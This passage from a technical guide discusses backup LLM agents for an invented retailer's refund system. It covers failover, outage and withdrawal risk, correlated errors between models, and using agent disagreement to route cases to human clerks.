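|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 (stronger) | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol (stronger) | 36% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 (weaker) | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna (weaker) | 79% | 53% |

A stronger backup model did better without the weaker model's transcript, while a weaker backup benefited from having the stronger model's transcript. For the Claude pair, rescuing a task with the full transcript cost $1.61 on average. Discarding the earlier work and restarting with Opus solved more tasks and cost $0.90, including the cost of the discarded work.

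Ganz and colleagues didn't test switches between companies or between models of similar strength, which most failovers involve. Their results are still a reason not to forward everything by default. A refund case takes only about six steps, so the backup can restart the reasoning with little extra work. But it has to build on the actions already taken, because a payment can't be discarded the way a code edit can. The backup should therefore receive the verified list of completed and pending actions, and read the order, policy and customer's message for itself. After misconduct, the retailer should also withhold the main agent's transcript, because it may contain the malicious instruction that caused the misconduct.

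Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the backup before relying on it, logging which model wrote each turn, and watching the first replies after a switch. The retailer can start the backup partway through saved refund cases, with some steps complete and the payment result missing. A shadow run that always starts from a new request would not test whether the backup can take over a case in progress.

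### How much downtime a second service removes

A model service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If a second service is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

Independence does nearly all the work in that calculation. Let q be the share of time each service is down and β the share of that downtime with a common cause, such as a network fault that affects both. The pair is then down for

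βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q at 0.005 and β at 10%, the first term is 4.4 hours a year and the second is about 11 minutes. The total is about 4.6 hours, or 21 times the figure for independent services. Almost all of it comes from common-cause failures, so reducing other failures in both services would barely help.

The switch can fail too. If it fails in 5% of the outages that affect only the main service, the retailer loses about two more hours a year. Both agents also depend on the payment company, which a second model can't replace. If the payment company is available 99.9% of the time, it adds nearly nine hours of downtime a year. These figures are averages over many years. A fault that affects both agents might cause no trouble for three years and then stop everything for a day.

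The retailer would gain little from this. At stage 4, the agent decides about three small requests an hour, so 44 hours of outages a year would leave the clerks about 140 requests. At five minutes each, that is less than 12 hours of work, so it is hard to justify a backup agent with live payment permission by the time saved alone.

Published research on outages explains their causes better than it measures how often providers fail together. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 high-severity incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. Competing providers are also most likely to share infrastructure, because they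 may rent computers from the same cloud company or send traffic through the same network. But a count of one company's incidents can't show how often its competitors were down at the same time, so the 10% above is an assumption.

Providers sometimes fail together. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. An outage at one large provider could also overload another if thousands of customers switch to the same backup within minutes. Before choosing a backup, the retailer should ask both providers which clouds and networks they depend on, and find out whether a failure in its own gateway or login system would take both agents down.

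### When a provider withdraws a model

A withdrawal can last much longer than an outage. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers.

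The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce. Customers had lost the model for roughly 450 hours, about as much downtime as a service with 99.5% availability has in ten years. An outage that long would have given the retailer's clerks about 120 hours of extra work in under three weeks, which is a much stronger reason to have a backup than ordinary outages provide.

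Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so even a backup from the same company would have worked. Staging would also have limited the harm. A retailer that began testing Fable 5 on its release day would have been in the first week of its shadow run when the order came, and an older model or its staff would still have been doing the live work.

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November. Cursor's customers therefore faced losing OpenAI's models within a product they used. OpenAI's contract let it cancel after a change of ownership, and it said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It also refused to supply new models before the cutoff.

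Developers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, but *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reported that this wouldn't work for background agents, automations or the command-line tool. The workaround therefore suited programmers working interactively better than agents running unattended. Cursor also offered models from other companies, and its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of its model traffic.

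The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without giving a new end date. On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, adds the GPT-6 family, and strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output. Customers who had moved to another model by the deadline hadn't needed to, but they couldn't have known that in October.

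Ordinary retirements come with more warning. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5 and o3 from its programming interface on 11 December 2026. Requests to those models would return errors, with no automatic replacement. Versions that customers had fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) would stop working the same day.

Notice of a model's withdrawal is useful only if it is longer than the time a replacement needs to qualify for its permissions. A four-week shadow run and a 5% canary with settled outcomes take the retailer nearly 23 weeks, so six months' notice is just enough. Cursor's customers had 11 weeks' notice, and Fable 5's had none. Account closures need 30 weeks of evidence, which is longer than any of these notice periods. The retailer therefore has to start testing the backup before it has any reason to expect a withdrawal, or accept that staff will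 do the work for several months.

The European Union requires financial companies to plan for such losses. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, insurers, payment institutions and others. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for any technology service they buy that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must deal with the provider's failure, a decline in the quality of the service and the end of the contract. The company must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. It must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move its data. The contract must include an adequate transition period.

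The act doesn't require a second model on standby. A bank could plan to return the work to its own staff, if it has enough of them and the plan works when tested. A contractual transition period would help in a dispute like Cursor's, but it couldn't have kept Fable 5 running against a government order.

The act usually doesn't cover an ordinary retailer, though it would probably cover a European payment company that the retailer uses. The retailer can still write its own exit plan, which should name who orders the switch, what replaces the agent for each kind of action, and how many clerks are available until the replacement is ready. The retailer should also keep its prompts, settled cases, decision logs and any training examples in its own storage. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI scheduled its Agent Builder and evaluations dashboard to close on 30 November 2026, so a customer that kept its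 tests only there could have lost them just when it needed to compare replacements. To test the plan, the retailer can disable the main agent for one ordinary working day, without warning the clerks, and count how many refunds are late, missing or paid twice.

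## How far different models fail on different cases

A backup agent can correct the main agent's mistakes only where the two decide differently. Suppose the invented retailer finds that its main agent got 49 of a week's 2,000 requests wrong, and it gives those 49 to a backup built on another company's model. The backup would probably get several of them wrong, because cases that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others too. Both agents have an overall error rate of 2.45%, so if their errors were independent, the backup would get only about one of the 49 wrong.

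### Why hard cases produce shared errors

The theory comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, all the programs run on every input, and the majority answer is used. The method works well if the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model that explains why keeping the teams apart isn't enough to ensure independent failures.

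Let θ(x) be the difficulty of case x, meaning the probability that a program fails on it if someone picks that program at random from all those the teams might have written. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between cases. The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. The second term is zero if every case is equally difficult and positive otherwise, so uneven difficulty raises the joint failure rate even if the teams have no contact with each other.

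Suppose 90% of the retailer's requests are ordinary, and each agent gets 0.5% of them wrong. The other 10% are ambiguous, perhaps because the customer doesn't say which of two lamps broke, and each agent gets 20% of those wrong. The average error rate is

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.0245, or 2.45%

and the joint error rate is

0.9 × 0.005² + 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.0040, or 0.40%

If the two agents' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.06% of requests (0.0245²), or about one in a week of 2,000 requests. Instead, both are wrong on about eight, or 0.40%. The backup errs on about 16% of the 49 requests the main agent got wrong (0.40 divided by 2.45). Ambiguous requests account for 82% of the main agent's errors, and the backup gets one in five ambiguous requests wrong.

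Uneven difficulty also limits what voting can achieve. The journal version of Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gives a condition under which using several programs is better than using one. A condition is necessary because voting can make errors more likely. If three agents each fail on a case with probability θ, a majority vote fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is lower than θ if θ is below one half and higher if θ is above it. In the refund example, a vote among three agents would reduce the weekly errors from 49 to about 21, while independent agents would make only three or four. If a badly written sentence in the returns policy misled 60% of agents, a vote would be wrong about 65% of the time on the cases it affected.

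### When different methods help

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both programs come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each program to come from a different one, so that a case can be hard for program A and easy for program B:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both programs. It is negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* by generalising a model of redundant hardware.

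The invented figures below show two refund agents with different weaknesses.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | Main agent's error rate | Backup's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Unclear photograph | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Ambiguous message | 10% | 1% | 20% |

Each agent gets 2.5% of requests wrong. They fail together on 0.042%, less than the 0.063% expected if their errors were independent. If the backup also had trouble with photographs and not with messages, its overall error rate would still be 2.5%, but the two agents would fail together on about 0.40% of requests, nearly ten times as many. The overall error rates therefore don't show how often the agents fail together.

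Mixing methods has a mathematical advantage even without a negative covariance. Because (θA − θB)² can't be negative, θA × θB is never more than the average of θA² and θB². The probability that a pair from two methods fails together is therefore no higher than the average of the probabilities for a pair from the first method and a pair from the second. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case for this reason, but also considers a negative covariance unlikely. Two copies of one finished program are even worse because they fail on exactly the same cases.

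### From student programmers to coding agents

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program for the same missile-defence problem. Each program checked 15 geometric conditions on a set of radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor. It had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

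Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say that it tested one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Programs that fail together more often than independence would predict can still be better in combination than alone.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI agents in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models, each running in one of five coding tools, and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs then made no errors in a million tests.

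The other 21 failed together more often than chance would predict. If all the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed on about 115 of the million tests, but they did so on 429. The gap was much larger among the 13 Pascal programs, which would have had about three shared failures if they had failed independently but had 419.

Using different coding tools only modestly reduced how often programs failed on exactly the same tests. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same tests in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same tool and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different tools.

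Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle with the longest side as its diameter can contain them. Models from different companies made this mistake, and rewriting the program in another language didn't remove it. Other errors occurred because the specification was unclear about how to measure an angle, and two reasonable methods gave different answers when the angle was very close to the limit.

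Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement comes from outvoting one very bad program with 10,469 failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. The median was zero both with and without voting. About 68% of the groups made no errors, compared with 56% of the single programs, and the worst group failed 419 tests.

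Voting therefore protected well against choosing a bad program by accident, but poorly against a mistake that many programs made. Someone who carefully chose a single program might have done as well. All the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first 200 tests also passed the million tests, although nobody could have known that from the first 200.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

The missile-defence problem is a single task, so its results may depend on a few awkward conditions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on an average of about 30 more tests.

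Their measure of shared failure allows for how many tests each program fails. If program i fails Fᵢ of T tests and program j fails Fⱼ, independence predicts

Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

shared failures. Two programs that each fail six of 30 tests should have 1.2 failures in common. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs had significantly more than the predicted number. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was about 72%. Redundancy is therefore weakest on the unusual inputs where an operator would most like a second opinion.

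Nogueira and colleagues also compared the reliability gained by voting among three programs with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Overall, the observed gain was 0.43 of the expected gain. It was 0.27 when the same model wrote all three programs, and 0.24 when the same model wrote five. Average reliability, the share of problems on which every test passed, rose only from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

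Using different models helped more than anything else the researchers varied, and groups that mixed models achieved 0.44 of the independent gain. Mixing languages raised the figure from 0.37 to 0.44, while mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44, so asking a model to be unconventional did little to make its errors different. The retailer therefore has reason not to treat one model with two sets of instructions as two independent agents.

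The researchers read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying fault. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how its values were arranged. Programs that fail different tests can therefore share a weakness, which might make them fail identically on other inputs.

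Neither recent experiment tested live decisions. A finished program repeats the same bug on every matching input, while a refund agent reads each case, chooses what to look up and may decide differently on a second run. Nogueira and colleagues argue that errors are most likely to be independent on clear, self-contained problems and that messier work should produce more shared errors. That is plausible for refunds, where the policy may be vague, but agents can also differ in what evidence they gather. The 0.43 is therefore a reason to be cautious about assuming independence, but it can't serve as an estimate for the retailer's agents. The study also left out the largest models, and several of the twelve it tested are now old.

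### Shared errors in answers and forecasts

Tests on multiple-choice questions are closer to individual decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from 71 models to about 14,000 four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten choices, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

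More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On the four-choice questions, having the same developer raised the match rate by only about two percentage points after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A different developer is therefore weak evidence that a backup model makes different mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A buyer should ask whether a backup is the main model under a different brand.

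*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) tested forecasts of real events by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast, and found that the models' errors correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.82. He concludes that the three models behave like a single source with some noise.

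The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same outcome goes into every model's error. Imagine two forecasters who each pick a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose half the events happen. Their forecasts have nothing in common, yet their errors have a correlation of

Var(outcome) / [Var(outcome) + Var(forecast)] = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

That is about what Spiro found. All three models in his data also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared weakness. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

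A buyer would like to know which models fail together before paying people to check the models' decisions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou proposed a way to predict this from ordinary writing. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well the answers from each pair of models compressed together. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They then removed the part of the measure that came only from how often each character appeared.

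Pairs that were less similar by this measure shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average rank correlation was modest, at −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was negative on all ten. Excess shared failure was 48% lower among the least similar pairs than among the most similar. The retailer could use such a test to shortlist candidates but couldn't rely on it to choose between them, because Tieman and Markou didn't test agents or whether picking dissimilar models makes a combined system more reliable.

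### How much agreement is too much

All these studies compare shared errors with some expected amount, and the conclusion can depend on the amount they expect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, February 2026) argues this. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study of correlated errors.

The simplest baseline predicts agreement from each model's accuracy alone, as in the earlier comparison between the agent and the staff, and counts any further agreement as excess. But two models will agree more than it predicts if both find the same questions easy, even if neither has any peculiar habit in common with the other. Jo and colleagues therefore added difficulty to the baseline. In their version, the probability that model j gets question i right is

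Φ(aᵢ × sⱼ + dᵢ)

Here sⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the question is, and aᵢ determines how strongly ability affects the result. Φ turns the total into a probability. On the same two leaderboards as the 2025 study, they found that most of the excess agreement shrank sharply and some became slightly negative.

This isn't conclusive, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between the models' errors seemed to disappear, since the calculation treated any question that all of them got wrong as simply hard. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models, which showed that some of those questions weren't hard for every model. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden features can explain any pattern of shared errors as independent.

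The refund example shows the same disagreement. The two agents fail together nearly seven times as often as expected under a baseline that uses only accuracy (0.40% against 0.06%). On ambiguous requests, however, each agent fails 20% of the time and both fail together 4% of the time, which is the rate expected if their failures were independent, so an analyst who allows for ambiguity would find no excess.

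A joint error loses the retailer the same money whether or not the models share a weakness, so the retailer should use the actual joint error rate to estimate the damage. Comparing that rate with the 4% baseline helps it choose a remedy. If adjudicators find that both agents are wrong on 20 of the week's 200 ambiguous requests, rather than the eight the baseline predicts, the models may share a weakness, and another model might help. If they find eight, a clearer policy or a question to the customer is more likely to help than another model.

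### Counting shared errors in the shadow log

Published correlations can help the retailer choose candidates, but only its own cases can show how often two agents fail together on refunds. If the backup runs in shadow mode alongside the main agent, the log contains both agents' decisions on each request. With the invented rates used earlier, a typical week looks like this once adjudicators have settled every case.

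| | Backup right | Backup wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Main agent right** | 1,910 | 41 |
| **Main agent wrong** | 41 | 8 |

The backup repeats eight of the main agent's 49 errors, or about 16%, and this share is the most useful figure. One week is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 29%. Four such weeks would narrow it to about 12% to 22%. The real uncertainty is larger if a delivery problem produces a batch of similar requests.

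As in the comparison with the staff, the disagreements contain none of the shared errors. Reading all 2,000 cases at $4 each would cost $8,000, but nearly all the shared errors are among the 200 ambiguous requests. The adjudicators can instead read the disagreements and the 136 ambiguous requests on which the agents agree, a total of 218 cases, for $872. They also need to read a small random sample of the remaining cases, because the retailer may not recognise every kind of request that confuses both models.

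This method works for errors that happen every week, but it can't show that two agents will almost never fail together on something much rarer, such as closing thousands of accounts. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent in software that must be extremely reliable. Multiplying two small error rates relies on that assumption and hides the lack of evidence for it.

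### Using disagreement to call a person

A second agent can also work alongside the main one permanently. Both decide each request, the payment goes ahead if they agree, and a clerk decides if they don't. In the example, clerks receive 82 requests a week, about 4% of the total. If the clerks decide correctly, they catch 41 of the main agent's 49 errors, leaving eight. A vote among three agents would leave about 21, because a third model is less likely than a clerk to resolve an ambiguous request correctly.

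The clerks' reviews cost $328 a week at $4 each. Running the second agent at 10 cents a request adds $200, so the total is $528, or about $13 for each error caught. Catching an error is worth $13 on an $80 refund but not on a $10 one. The retailer could run the second agent only on larger refunds and on account closures.

Eckhardt and Lee made a similar point about software in general, that a system which detects a failure can pass control to a higher authority. A disagreement between agents signals a failure, even though it doesn't show which agent is wrong. Comparing agents catches more errors when there are more than two possible answers, because two mistaken agents may choose different wrong ones. For example, an agent might be able to pay, decline, send a replacement or ask for a photo. If two mistaken agents chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as the models did on four-choice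 questions, about three of the eight shared errors would appear as disagreements and reach a clerk.

The second agent, like an adjudicator, should decide without seeing the first agent's answer. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company or model family, because it marks wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself.

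Two agents can agree and both be wrong, just as an agent and the staff can. In the example, the agents agree on 1,918 requests and are wrong on eight of them, or 0.4%. All eight errors are among the 136 ambiguous requests on which they agree, an error rate of nearly 6%. Clerks should therefore see some ambiguous requests even when the agents agree.

### A stronger model or a less similar one

In Nogueira and colleagues' results, the pair with the least similar errors, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the independent gain in groups of three, the highest of any pair. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS achieved alone. A less similar partner can correct more errors, but the best single model may still beat the combination if the partner outvotes that model when it is right.

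The right choice of second model depends on what it is for. Suppose the retailer has two candidates. These invented results cover a week of 2,000 requests, in which the main agent makes 49 errors.

| | Stronger, more similar | Weaker, less similar |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when working alone | 40 | 100 |
| Main agent's errors that it repeats | 20 | 5 |
| Disagreements for clerks to settle | 49 | 139 |
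| Cost of those reviews at $4 each | $196 | $556 |

During an outage, the main agent isn't making decisions, so it doesn't matter whether the backup makes similar errors. The stronger model is the better backup because it would make 60 fewer errors a week. As a permanent check on the main agent, the weaker model leaves 15 fewer errors but costs an extra $360 in clerks' time. That is $24 per error avoided, which is reasonable for $80 refunds but not for $15 ones.

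Switching to a backup after the main agent makes bad decisions falls between these uses. The backup must handle new requests well without repeating the error that caused the stop. The retailer should test both candidates on the cases the main agent got wrong and then on a random sample of ordinary requests. The weaker model might get 44 of the 49 failed cases right and still be a poor replacement, because it would make 100 errors of its own in a normal week.

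The retailer could keep the stronger model for outages and use the weaker one to check large refunds, but it would then have to maintain three agents.

### What a second model adds and what it leaves in place

The estimate of shared errors depends on both agents, so the retailer has to redo it when either model changes. If each provider replaces its model twice a year, the retailer has to make four new comparisons a year, on top of gathering the evidence for each agent's own permissions.

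A second provider also receives the customers' personal data, and a second set of keys can leak. Adding a second agent can help or hinder an attacker, depending on how the retailer combines the two. Suppose a false story has a 10% chance of fooling each agent, independently of the other. The story succeeds 19% of the time if either agent can approve the payment, and 1% of the time if both must approve it. Requiring both also means that more honest customers have to wait for a clerk.

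Attackers will also change the mix of requests. If they learn that ambiguous messages work and raise the share of such messages from 10% to 30%, the agents' shared errors triple from about eight a week to 24. Disagreements rise from 82 a week to 206, so the clerks have less time for each case while the cases get harder. When disagreements rise suddenly, the retailer should therefore check for fraud as well as for a fault in one of the models.

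Some causes of error remain whichever models the retailer buys. Suppose the returns policy allows 30 days without stating whether they start when the customer orders the lamp or when it arrives. Two very different models may both count from the order date and refuse an honest customer, and because they agree, no clerk will see the case. If the courier's system records the wrong delivery date, both models will make the same wrong decision even if they reason perfectly from that date. Checking the agents against settled cases that contain the same misreading would also mark both as correct.

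The retailer can look for these problems by grouping shared errors by the policy sentence, data field or tool that led to them. Ron and colleagues similarly suggest using errors common to many programs to locate ambiguous parts of a specification. If five of the eight weekly errors come from the 30-day rule, rewriting one sentence could prevent more of them than replacing either model. For wrong delivery dates, the second agent needs a different source, such as the courier's signed receipt, because another model reading the same field can't detect the mistake.
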